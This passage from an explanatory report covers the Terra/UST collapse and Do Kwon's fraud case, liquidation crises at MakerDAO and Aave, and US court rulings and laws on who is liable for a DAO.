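Most UST went into Anchor, a lending protocol on Terra that paid depositors about 19.5% a year. In early 2022, the large lending protocols on Ethereum paid 2–3% on other dollar stablecoins. Anchor could not earn 19.5% from its borrowers. Liu and colleagues calculate that Anchor's borrowing rate, net of rewards paid to borrowers, was always lower than its deposit rate. Some users therefore borrowed from Anchor and deposited the money back into it. These loans made up between 20% and 60% of Anchor's total lending.

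Terraform and a foundation it had set up covered the difference. They put $71 million into Anchor's reserve in July 2021 and 510 million UST in February 2022, and raised both sums by exchanging LUNA for new UST. By April 2022 the subsidy was costing $6 million a day.

The 26 addresses that exchanged the most LUNA for UST accounted for 90% of the volume, and Terraform controlled 24 of them, so the growth in UST did not come mainly from outside traders responding to its price. In November 2021 Terra's voters passed two proposals from Kwon to convert 88.7 million LUNA from a community fund into UST. These conversions alone raised the supply of UST from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion. By May 2022 the supply was 18.5 billion, of which Anchor held about 12 billion.

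Anchor was a DAO with a governance token called ANC. ANC holders gained when deposits grew, while the risk that the subsidy would become unpayable fell largely on holders of LUNA and UST. In March 2022, after a long public argument about the deposit rate, ANC holders voted to let it fall by up to 1.5 percentage points a month, starting on 1 May. At that speed it would have taken most of a year to reach the rates on Ethereum, but the run began six days after the first cut.

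### The run of May 2022

Confidence was already weakening in April. LUNA's price peaked at $119 on 5 April and then fell with the rest of the market, and more depositors were leaving Anchor. *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024) detected unusual sales of UST on 3 and 19 April.

On 7 May, two large wallets withdrew between 375 million and 400 million UST from Anchor. One began sending UST to Binance at about 5 a.m. (UTC). The other moved 175 million to Ethereum around noon but did not sell it right away. At 9:44 p.m. Terraform took 150 million UST out of a trading pool on Curve, as part of a planned move to a new pool. Four minutes later the first wallet withdrew another 85 million and sold it on Curve. It received 84.5 million USDC, a dollar-backed stablecoin, according to *Data Depth and Core-based Trend Detection on Blockchain Transaction Networks*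 (2023). Other large holders followed, including the second wallet, which sold 150 million UST. UST's price on Curve fell to 2.5% below a dollar before Terraform's trading programs brought it most of the way back.

For two more days, Terraform and the Luna Foundation Guard, a non-profit that Kwon had launched in January to hold reserves, bought UST, and it stayed near a dollar. Late on 9 May, the total market value of LUNA fell to that of UST. Many traders took this to mean that LUNA could no longer cover the UST in existence. Withdrawals from Anchor sped up, and UST dropped to $0.75.

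Liu and colleagues put the cost of the defence at about $2.5 billion, including 80,071 bitcoin, while *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022) puts it at over $3 billion. The lower figure comes from an audit that the foundation published in November 2022. US prosecutors say that Kwon circulated a misleading "third party audit" after the crash, and they may mean this one, so the figure needs some caution. Either sum was far too small, since $2.5 billion spread over 18.5 billion UST is about 14 cents each.

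Between 7 and 13 May, users exchanged 7.42 billion UST for LUNA. LUNA's supply rose from under 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell to a tiny fraction of a cent. Anchor depositors made surprisingly little use of this swap, exchanging at most 700 million of their 12 billion UST. They sent most of the rest to ordinary exchanges, probably because of the swap's fees and the risk that LUNA would fall further before they could sell it. Alameda Research, a trading firm tied to the exchange FTX, did use the swap because it could sell LUNA on FTX on favourable terms.

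The newly minted LUNA also carried votes. All the LUNA in existence on 11 May made up less than 0.02% of the supply two days later. Terraform exchanged a large amount of its own UST for LUNA to keep control of the network. The rule meant to stabilize UST's price had made it possible to take over the organization, much as cheap tokens had at Build Finance and Term.

On 13 May Terra's validators halted the blockchain, and the exchange between UST and LUNA stopped. UST was worth less than $0.20 by the end of that day. On 27 May Terraform and its supporters launched a replacement blockchain with no algorithmic stablecoin.

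Anyone could see large depositors withdrawing from Anchor, but small depositors reacted much later. By the end of 12 May, depositors with over 10 million UST had withdrawn almost everything, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST still had about half their money in Anchor. The smallest depositors kept adding money until 10 May, perhaps because they thought UST was a bargain.

| UST in Anchor before the run | Average loss |
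|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 76% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 32% |
| Over 10 million | 26% |

Depositors who had used several exchanges or moved money between blockchains lost less than others with similar balances. Depositors with older addresses lost more, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some of them had seen UST recover in 2021 and expected it to recover again.

### Iron Finance

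A smaller stablecoin, Iron Finance's IRON, had failed in a similar way in June 2021. Holders could redeem each IRON for roughly 75 cents of USDC and 25 cents of the project's own token, TITAN. Each dollar redeemed therefore issued only about a quarter as much of the second token as it would have at Terra. This was still enough to cause a spiral, and TITAN fell from about $60 to almost nothing within a day or so. IRON kept much more of its value than UST later would, trading at around 75 cents, because holders still had a claim on the USDC.

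*Stablecoins* (2025), a research survey, likens Iron's collapse to a bank run. It also reports an argument that coins supported only by a second token are inherently prone to bubbles and to collapse when the bubble ends.

### A bank run or a bad design

Terra's collapse closely resembled a bank run. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if everyone withdraws on the same day, and each depositor has a reason to run if the others are running. In *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (2022), Uhlig models holders who sell once the chance of a halt in redemptions passes their own threshold, and estimates that most waited until that chance was fairly high. This would explain why the crash took days rather than minutes. Terra had no deposit insurance or central bank to slow the run, and the public ledger probably sped it up by showing traders who was leaving.

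The comparison with a bank run is weaker when it comes to assets. A sound bank in a panic owns loans that borrowers will repay, so a central bank can lend against them until the panic passes. Terra's main asset was the market value of LUNA, which depended on the confidence that depositors were losing. Lending $18.5 billion against LUNA on 9 May would mostly have financed withdrawals.

This supports the view that the design was at fault. *Defending the Peg* (2026) attributes the collapse primarily to the lack of collateral, worsened by panic selling. Economic models that Liu and colleagues review imply that coins without outside collateral can survive small falls in demand but are vulnerable to a run after a large one. Stablecoins with enough outside collateral, such as Dai, do not depend on their issuer's own token in this way. Iron, which a different team ran, failed by the same route, which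 is further evidence against the design.

But the design did not determine how large UST grew or how quickly its users might leave. Terraform made both problems worse by issuing billions of UST and paying a yield that attracted people who had little other reason to hold it. Liu and colleagues say they can't be certain that the run was inevitable. A smaller UST that people used mainly for payments might have lasted longer, but it would still have had no protection against a large fall in demand.

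*Stablecoins* attributes the collapse partly to an attack, while Liu and colleagues think manipulation by a single party is unlikely because many large holders left for good reasons. In February 2026 the administrator winding up Terraform sued the trading firm Jane Street, which some analysts have linked to the first wallet. The administrator alleges that Jane Street used inside information and hastened the collapse, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Sued for Insider Trading by Terraform Administrator* (2026). Jane Street denies this and says the administrator is trying to make it pay for Terraform's own fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Seeks Dismissal of Terraform Insider-Trading Suit* (2026). If the allegation is true, it would help explain why the run began on 7 May, but not why UST had so little backing.

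### The hidden rescue of 2021

UST lost its dollar peg a year before the crash. In May 2021 China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, and LUNA fell from $16 to $4, which brought its total market value down nearly to that of UST. Wealthy depositors withdrew from Anchor while poorer ones kept adding money. UST fell below 92 cents and then recovered, and Kwon presented the recovery as proof that the automatic exchange worked.

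In fact, the exchange had failed to restore the price on its own. Tai Mo Shan, a subsidiary of the trading company Jump, had bought large amounts of UST under a deal with Kwon. FX News Group's *Tai Mo Shan to pay $123M for misleading investors* reports the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) findings that Terraform improved the firm's right to buy LUNA at a discount and that the firm bought more than $20 million of UST. An earlier SEC lawsuit alleged that Jump's net purchases were more than 62 million UST. Tai Mo Shan paid about $123 million to settle in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings, according to The Block's *SEC fines Jump Trading subsidiary $123 million for propping up TerraUSD stablecoin* (2024).

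Terraform also supported UST by exchanging it for LUNA. The company made almost all such exchanges during the 2021 scare, and Liu and colleagues presume that it kept the new LUNA instead of selling it. If so, the exchanges removed UST from the market without the LUNA sales that drive a death spiral. Terraform could afford to do this because only 2–2.5 billion UST existed at the time.

Kwon pleaded guilty in New York in August 2025 to one count of wire fraud and to conspiring to commit commodities, securities and wire fraud. He admitted in court that he had made "false and misleading statements" about why UST regained its price, by not disclosing the trading firm's role (Reuters, *Do Kwon pleads guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

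Kwon's two guilty pleas do not establish every detail of the prosecutors' wider claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* says that he controlled the supposedly independent Luna Foundation Guard and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it. It also says that he described Mirror, a protocol on Terra for trading imitation stocks, as decentralized while he secretly controlled it and used trading bots to manipulate its prices.

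On 11 December 2025 Judge Paul Engelmayer sentenced Kwon to 15 years in prison. The judge called his crimes "a fraud of epic generational scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *Do Kwon Gets 15 Years for $40 Billion Terraform Fraud* (2025). Kwon also faces charges in South Korea, and US prosecutors agreed not to oppose a transfer abroad after he serves half his sentence.

The hidden rescue probably made the losses in the 2022 run much larger, though it did not directly cause the run. If UST had failed in 2021, about 2 billion tokens would have been in circulation. Once the price recovered, withdrawals from Anchor slowed and new deposits resumed, and the UST market was about nine times larger by the time of the 2022 run. During that run, unlike in 2021, traders knew that Terraform and the foundation were spending reserves, and could see that the reserves were too small.

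The public prices and transactions in 2021 were consistent with a working algorithm, but outsiders did not know about the private agreement that explained why someone was buying. A DAO or an agent-run firm that survives a crisis may likewise have had help that does not appear in its records, so its survival is weak evidence of autonomy unless somebody has checked who acted and who paid them.

### Compensation and current law

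Kwon forfeited just over $19 million, about 0.05% of the $40 billion that investors lost. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Kwon, 23 Cr. 151 (PAE) (Terraform Labs Fraud)* explains that victims can apply for a share once the government has sold the forfeited property, and can also file claims in Terraform's bankruptcy. In 2024, Terraform and Kwon agreed to a $4.55 billion settlement with the SEC after a federal court found them liable for fraud and unregistered securities offerings.

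Lawsuits against other companies have had mixed results. In September 2026 a judge allowed most of a proposed class action against Jump to go ahead, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*. In November a federal judge in California dismissed a UST holder's case against the exchange Coinbase. CoinLab's *Judge Tosses TerraUSD Holder's Class Action Against Coinbase* (2026) reports that the judge found the risks had been disclosed and the holder had not shown that UST was a security.

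Newer laws focus on reserves. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires approved issuers of payment stablecoins to hold at least one dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each dollar of coins. A coin like UST could not meet that standard, but it may fall outside the Act's definition of a payment stablecoin. The definition requires an issuer who is obliged to redeem the coin for a fixed amount of money, and UST's holders could only exchange it for LUNA. The Act orders the Treasury to study coins that rely solely on another token from the same creator, but does not ban them outright.

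The European Union is stricter. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, whose stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024, makes no exception for algorithmic stablecoins. Only a bank or a licensed electronic-money company may offer the public a token that tracks a single official currency, and the issuer must redeem the token at face value in money whenever a holder asks.

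## Automated lending and liquidation in market crashes

Lending protocols also rely on automatic rules, but unlike Terra they hold outside collateral worth more than the loans. In a crash, someone has to buy that collateral before its value drops below the debt. At MakerDAO in March 2020, some of it sold for nothing. Aave, the largest lending protocol, lost little in a crash in October 2025 but far more six months later, when it accepted unbacked collateral.

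### How a loan works without a loan officer

Nobody at a lending protocol checks a borrower's income. The borrower deposits collateral, such as ether, in a smart contract and can then borrow up to a set percentage of its value. At Aave the money comes from other users, who deposit it to earn interest. An oracle reports prices, and the protocol compares each loan with its collateral. Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Signals and Spoils*, give Aave's test, which for one kind of collateral comes to:

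Health factor = (amount of collateral × price × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

If the result falls below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt in exchange for collateral worth slightly more, a process called liquidation.

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether and borrows $14,000 in stablecoins. The liquidation threshold is 80% and the liquidator's bonus is 5%.

| Ether price | Value of collateral | Health factor | Result |
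|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20,000 | 1.14 | The loan is safe |
| $1,750 | $17,500 | 1.00 | The loan is at its limit |
| $1,700 | $17,000 | 0.97 | A liquidator repays $7,000 and takes $7,350 of ether |
| $1,300, if nobody has acted | $13,000 | 0.74 | The ether no longer covers the debt |

The lenders have lost nothing after the liquidation at $1,700. The borrower now owes $7,000 against $9,650 of ether, and the health factor is back up to 1.10.

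The lenders are safe as long as liquidators act before ether's price falls to $1,470, where the 10 ether are worth exactly the debt plus the bonus. At $1,300, a liquidator would pay at most $12,381 for all the ether. That would leave $1,619 of "bad debt", which nobody has a reason to repay. The lenders would bear that loss unless the DAO covered it.

Token holders, or specialists they hire, choose the liquidation threshold, the bonus, the accepted collateral and the source of prices, though no person decides whether to sell a particular borrower's ether.

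### MakerDAO in March 2020

MakerDAO issues new Dai, its stablecoin, as loans to users who lock ether in a "vault". In 2020, when a vault's collateral fell below the required ratio, the protocol auctioned the collateral for Dai. Bidders, known as keepers, first raised their bids until one covered the debt and a penalty. They then competed to accept less collateral for that sum, and the protocol returned the rest to the vault's owner. The first sales under this process took place only in November 2019, according to *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020).

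On 12 March 2020, as investors panicked over the coronavirus, ether fell 43%, from $194 to $111 (Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*). So many people tried to move money at once that Ethereum's average transaction price rose to six or seven times what it would be a few days later, according to figures from the software company Consensys (2020).

MakerDAO's own review of the incident, *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), counts about four active keepers. The congestion disabled the Maker Foundation's keeper for several hours, and another ran out of Dai. The other two bid almost zero. Each auction ran for a limited time and went to the highest bidder, so these bids won whenever nobody else's bid got through.

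Keepers had to pay for the collateral in Dai, which borrowers also needed to repay their loans. Dai became scarce just as the auctions began, and its price rose as high as $1.126.

The extra collateral gave no protection against a zero bid. If a vault held $150 of ether against a debt of 100 Dai, the winner took all $150. The owner lost the $50 surplus, and 100 Dai stayed in circulation with no collateral backing them.

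The crash triggered 4,447 auctions, affected around 1,200 vaults and left a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) reports that liquidators at MakerDAO made $13.13 million that month. MakerDAO's review found too little evidence to say whether the zero bids were a deliberate attack.

The protocol's rules already made holders of MKR, its governance token, responsible for covering a shortfall. The protocol created new MKR and auctioned it for Dai, which reduced existing holders' share. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. Terra would later issue new tokens to meet its obligations too, but MakerDAO had a much smaller gap to fill, equal to about 6.5% of the 83 million Dai in existence on 1 April.

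MKR holders also voted to change the auction settings and to accept USDC, a dollar-backed stablecoin, as collateral. Accepting USDC reduced Dai's reliance on ether, which still backed about 90% of Dai on 1 April, according to MakerDAO's *Making Maker* (2020). It also made Dai partly dependent on USDC's issuer, which can freeze the coins, although MakerDAO's review denied that such assets made the protocol centralized.

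MakerDAO later replaced the auctions with sales in which the price starts high, at a level based on the oracle price, and falls until someone accepts it (*StableSims*, 2022). If the price falls too far, the sale stops until a keeper restarts it from a new oracle price. A lone bidder can no longer win by offering almost nothing, but the sale depends more on the oracle being right.

### Aave in October 2025

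On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, bitcoin fell about 12% in half an hour and ether about 20%. Some smaller tokens lost more than half their value in ten minutes. *Flash Crash Liquidations and Market Resilience* (Halm, 2025) puts liquidations across the crypto industry at about $19 billion.

Chaos Labs (2025), which then managed Aave's risk settings, reported that about $180 million of these liquidations were on Aave. They left roughly $500,000 of actual and expected bad debt, but Aave's DAO earned enough from liquidations to cover this and finish about $1.5 million ahead. Chaos Labs was reporting on its own work, but the transactions are public, and Blockworks' *Risk management is paramount* gives a similar volume of $193 million.

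Aave had about $30 billion in loans, some 360 times as much as MakerDAO in 2020, yet its shortfall was less than a tenth as large, partly because it had many more liquidators. Sevim and Torres found 2,986 Aave liquidations across four blockchains that day, and 53 liquidator addresses on Base alone. One firm may use several addresses, but MakerDAO had only four keepers. Many of Aave's liquidators sent transactions before a price update arrived, hoping to be first when it did. Blockworks adds that Aave accepted few of the small tokens that fell furthest.

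Aave also had an easier test. Ether fell about half as far as in March 2020, and prices soon rebounded.

The rebound mattered because Aave received some prices late. Aave had begun auctioning the right to act first after certain price updates, so that the DAO could keep some of the liquidators' profit. This system delayed some updates by five blocks, or about a minute. In that time, the reported price of the LINK token differed from the market price by 32%, and the reported price of Aave's own token differed by 45%. Chaos Labs blames the delays for part of the bad debt and says a longer fall could have produced more bad debt.

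The rules protected lenders better than borrowers. One borrower wrote on Aave's forum that, during a price dip that lasted minutes, a liquidator had repaid about $157,000 of their debt and taken 16,961 LINK at under $10 each. The borrower asked about a refund, since Aave had made a profit. Other members replied that the prices were genuine and nothing could be done.

### Fixed prices and market prices

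Aave also benefited from its risk managers' decision, long before the crash, to have the protocol value the stablecoin USDe the same as USDT, a larger stablecoin. USDe fell below $0.70 on Binance that day, and according to Blockworks, the decision prevented billions of dollars of liquidations. It had been controversial because if USDe had really lost its backing, Aave would have kept lending against it at far more than it was worth.

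Lenders elsewhere suffered that kind of loss less than a month later. In November 2025 the company behind a coin called xUSD disclosed a loss in its reserves, but some lending markets kept valuing the coin at its earlier price. Li and Xu (2026), in *When the Peg Breaks*, calculate that depositors in those markets lost $229.3 million. They describe how traders can exploit a fixed price. If a coin trades at $0.40 but a protocol values it at $1 and lends 90% of that, a trader can buy the coin, borrow $0.90 against it and never repay, leaving the lenders with a coin worth $0.40.

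Li and Xu found 15 cases between August 2023 and August 2026 in which lending markets valued a falling coin above its market price. Losses totaled $686.8 million, and lenders bore about two thirds of them.

Using the market price can also cause losses. When USDC fell to about $0.88 in March 2023, Aave's oracle lowered its price to match. Lenders lost only about $300,000, but borrowers had their collateral sold at prices that proved temporary. A fixed price works only if the coin recovers, so people have to judge in advance whether that is likely, and the protocol then applies their judgement automatically.

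### Two failures at Aave in 2026

When the market fell again in late January and early February 2026, liquidators seized $202 million of collateral on Aave and left only $30,000 of bad debt (Chaos Labs' *Aave Emerges Net Positive After Market Stress* (2026)). Aave's next two problems began without a market crash.

The first involved wstETH, a token for staked ether that slowly gains value against ordinary ether. Aave limits how fast its recorded value can rise, so that nobody can inflate it and borrow too much. The limit is based on a past exchange rate and its date. On 10 March a new automated program run by Chaos Labs made its first update. The stored rate was more than a year old and needed to rise by 6.1%, but the smart contract allowed at most 3% every three days. The program moved the date forward as if the whole increase had gone through. This put the limit below the true exchange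 rate, so Aave valued wstETH about 2.85% too low.

Liquidators responded as they would to a real price drop. They took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, argues in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that a simulation would have exposed the error before the update, and objects that outsiders could not inspect the program's code. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* accepts responsibility but calls the error a narrow edge case. It promises further checks and says the borrowers will be compensated from recovered liquidation profits and the DAO's treasury.

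The second problem was the theft from Kelp DAO on 18 April, after which Arbitrum's council froze some of the proceeds. The thief used a forged message to obtain 116,500 rsETH, Kelp's token for staked ether, that should have stayed locked up. According to Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the thief deposited 89,567 of these on Aave and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all in ether. The report says that Aave's contracts, oracles and liquidation rules worked as designed. They could not detect that the deposit was stolen or that part of the rsETH supply had lost its backing.

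Aave capped total rsETH deposits. Deposits reached the cap 15 minutes after the theft, and Li and Xu say this stopped further borrowing within minutes. Aave's guardians began freezing rsETH more than an hour later. By 20 April, borrowers had taken nearly all the ether in several of Aave's markets, so depositors could not withdraw.

The thief's loans still appeared to have enough collateral at the oracle's price. ForkLog (2026) reports that in May the DAO changed that price to make the loans eligible for liquidation, then restored it. Li and Xu put the lenders' loss at $195.3 million and say that Aave had still not written it off in September.

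### Preparing for the next crash

MakerDAO had also survived a fall of more than 80% in ether's price during Dai's first year, and Dai stayed close to a dollar. But that fall took months, which gave vault owners time to add collateral, and MakerDAO had not yet introduced the auctions that failed in March 2020.

Aave's success in October 2025 also does not show that it could handle a deeper fall. In April 2026 its service providers estimated how much debt on Ethereum would remain unpaid after a drop in the price of ether, assuming that liquidators acted as intended. The estimates cover loans of stablecoins and other assets whose prices do not move with ether's.

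| Fall in ether | Debt open to liquidation | Debt left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $53 million | $0.2 million |
| 30% | $217 million | $2.9 million |
| 40% | $605 million | $24.3 million |
| 50% | $940 million | $100.8 million |

A 50% fall in prices would leave about 600 times as much unpaid debt as a 20% fall. Loans also tend to reach their liquidation limits together. In *DeFi Lending*, Chiu and Danisman (2026) found that many Aave users borrow against collateral to buy more of it and that liquidations come in waves, though these waves have had little effect on wider markets. They consider this kind of lending viable "with proper governance".

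Lending protocols' risk settings, and the people who choose them, change between crashes. Chaos Labs announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Aave over disagreements about risk (Miller 2026, *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements*). A September proposal would have let Aave's users borrow up to 81% of the value of their bitcoin-backed tokens. *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips* (Wright 2026) calculates that a 4.7% fall in the tokens' price would then be enough to liquidate someone who had borrowed the maximum, compared with 6.4% before. Lenders would have a wider margin than borrowers, because liquidation starts while the collateral is still worth more than the debt. The proposal relied on data from August 2025 to August 2026 (Thompson 2026, *DeFi Lending Reprices Risk as Liquidations Return*), a period that includes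 the October 2025 crash but no one-day fall in ether like that of March 2020.

Prices fell sharply again in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* (2026) reports that ether dropped 12.7% in the 24 hours to early 5 December, reaching about $1,417. Three other Aave accounts held a total of $297 million of ether, more collateral than Aave had liquidated in the entire October 2025 crash, and would become eligible for liquidation if the price of ether fell another 2%.

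## Court rulings and statutes on who answers for a DAO

The borrowers whom Aave wrongly liquidated in March 2026 had to rely on a promise of compensation. To force a DAO to pay, a claimant needs a defendant that a court will recognize, but many DAOs have never registered as any kind of company. US regulators and judges have therefore had to fit them into older legal categories.

### The SEC's report on The DAO

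In July 2017, a year after the theft from The DAO, the SEC (2017) published an investigative report concluding that the fund's tokens were securities. Under US law, an investment counts as a security if people put money into a shared enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The DAO's tokens seemed not to meet the last condition, since investors were supposed to make the spending decisions themselves.

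The SEC judged that those votes gave holders little control and left them dependent on the curators and on Slock.it, the company whose founders had created The DAO. Holders could vote only on proposals that the curators had approved, and thousands of people using pseudonyms had no practical way to coordinate. The SEC brought no charges, but it warned other "virtual" organizations that securities law could apply to them.

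### Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, ran a protocol for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds. In August 2021 it handed these keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders and their company for $250,000 and sued the DAO for running an unregistered exchange.

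A plaintiff normally begins a lawsuit by delivering the papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no street address or officers. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its forum, where someone soon acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed next steps. Four outside groups, including the venture capital firm a16z, objected that the DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet.

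Judge William Orrick rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that because the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, it could also sue the organization that took them over. He had already required the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, after learning that they still held tokens. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023), he found that the DAO met California's test for an unincorporated association. Under that test, two or more people must join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose and act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness calls for treating them as a legal entity.

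Because nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, Judge Orrick ruled by default in June 2023. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who defended the DAO would be identifying themselves as a member and might become personally liable. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, because the Act's definition includes associations. Orrick fined it $643,542, the maximum for three violations, and banned it from further ones. He also ordered the removal of its website, which he thought might be the only way to make the ban effective.

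The judgment is weak evidence about who controlled Ooki, because in a default case the judge takes the plaintiff's well-pleaded allegations as true. It also left open which token holders belonged to the association. The CFTC counted those who had voted, arguing that a holder who votes "has voluntarily participated in the group" (quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*). CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from that definition, though Skadden (2022) notes that she would have supported a finding against the DAO as an association. The CFTC's definition gives cautious holders a reason not to vote, and lower turnout would make a DAO easier to take over.

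### Lido DAO

Partners are liable for more than members of an association usually are. In California each general partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A plaintiff could collect a whole judgment from one rich partner, who would then have to get the other partners to pay their shares. In March 2023 another federal judge in California, Larry Burns, let users who had lost money in a hack of bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor, sue its token holders as partners.

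Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO, the governance token of Lido DAO, on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss two months later. Lido pools users' ether, stakes it and keeps 5% of the rewards. Samuels sued Lido, arguing that LDO was an unregistered security and that Lido had to cover his loss. He also sued four investment firms, arguing that they were partners in Lido.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin CL came to court to argue that Lido was only software that ran without human management. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court as Orrick, replied that the alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people". According to the complaint, Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees.

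Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to. The investment firms objected that a new partner normally needs every existing partner's consent, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria answered that partners may change this rule by agreement, which can be implied. Lido's founders had set Lido up so that people could join by buying tokens.

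Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner, only those with enough votes to take a meaningful part in running the business. The judge applied this to each firm:

| Firm | What the complaint alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the supply, and guided development | Stays in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Bought $70 million of LDO and promised to take part in governance | Stays in the case |
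| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of LDO, then voted to sell itself more | Stays in the case ("a closer call") |
| Robot Ventures | Joined a group purchase, with no sign that it took part in governance | Dismissed |

Chhabria was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, so he too had to assume that the allegations were true. He said later evidence might shrink the partnership to the founders or extend it to everyone who holds LDO. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that a person who buys tokens later could take on unlimited liability for a DAO's past. A footnote in the ruling makes this less likely, because partners may not be liable for what happened before they joined. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court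 found that any right to private arbitration had lapsed, because nobody had invoked it until many months into the case.

The SEC treated The DAO's investors as passive, while Judge Chhabria thought some of Lido's investors might be managers. These views are compatible because both depend on how much influence a holder's votes carry. The same token could be a security for someone with 132 votes and a partnership share for a firm with 100 million.

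Courts have been more lenient towards people who only provide software. Buyers of scam tokens on Uniswap sued its developers and investors, and lost. Donoho reports that in February 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that a decentralized exchange like Uniswap was not plausibly a seller of the tokens. Chhabria distinguished that case from Lido's because Lido had issued and promoted LDO, while Uniswap's developers had not issued the scam tokens.

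### Tornado Cash

In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, a payment-mixing service, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The ban covered its smart contracts as well as its website. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) describes how six users sued, arguing that the contracts were not "property" that the sanctions law allows the government to block.

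The plaintiffs who challenged the Tornado Cash sanctions lost at first. The district court held that Tornado Cash was an entity and that its DAO had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue (BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*). A federal appeals court reversed this in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024. It reasoned that property must be capable of being owned. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove the contracts at issue, so nobody controlled them, including the developers (600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024)). Nobody could exclude other people from using them either (Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024)).

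The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change. Tornado Cash's DAO also controlled contracts that it could change, and the attacker who took control of its votes in 2023 gained power over those but could not alter the permanent ones. The judges did not need to decide whether the DAO was an entity. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but individuals could still be held responsible. That August, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges.

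### Legal status and agency

None of these decisions depended on whether the DAO was an agent. A legal person is something that can own property, make contracts and be sued. A shell company qualifies even if it has no staff, does nothing and has no picture of its situation. California's partnership rule does not require partners to reason together, or even to know that they are partners. The test for an unincorporated association comes closer to some philosophers' accounts of agency, since it requires mutual consent and a common purpose, but nobody contested the evidence for either in the Ooki DAO case.

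A group could also be an agent without having any legal status. The rulings are more useful as evidence about who has the power to override a DAO than about whether it is an agent. Judge Orrick asked who held the keys, Judge Chhabria asked who could influence the votes, and the appeals court in *Van Loon* found that nobody could change the smart contracts.

### Statutes written for DAOs

In 2021, Wyoming became the first US state to pass a law specifically for DAOs. It lets a DAO register as a limited liability company (LLC), whose members normally risk only what they put in. The founders could originally choose to make the company "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", meaning managed by the smart contract. An algorithmically managed DAO could register only if its smart contracts could be updated, a requirement the contracts in *Van Loon* would have failed. A 2022 amendment dropped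 the algorithmically managed category, so management now rests with the members, or with the members and smart contracts together.

Early users of the law included American CryptoFed, which planned a currency system, and CityDAO, which bought land in Wyoming. Many DAOs are a poor fit for an LLC because their membership changes with every token trade. In 2024 Wyoming added a legal form for them, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA).

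| | General partnership | Wyoming DAO LLC | DUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it begins | People run a business together; no filing | Founders file articles with the state | At least 100 members agree to form one for a nonprofit purpose |
| Who owes its debts | The partnership and every partner | The company | The association |
| What happens to profits | Partners share them | Members can receive them | The association can earn them but can't pay dividends |

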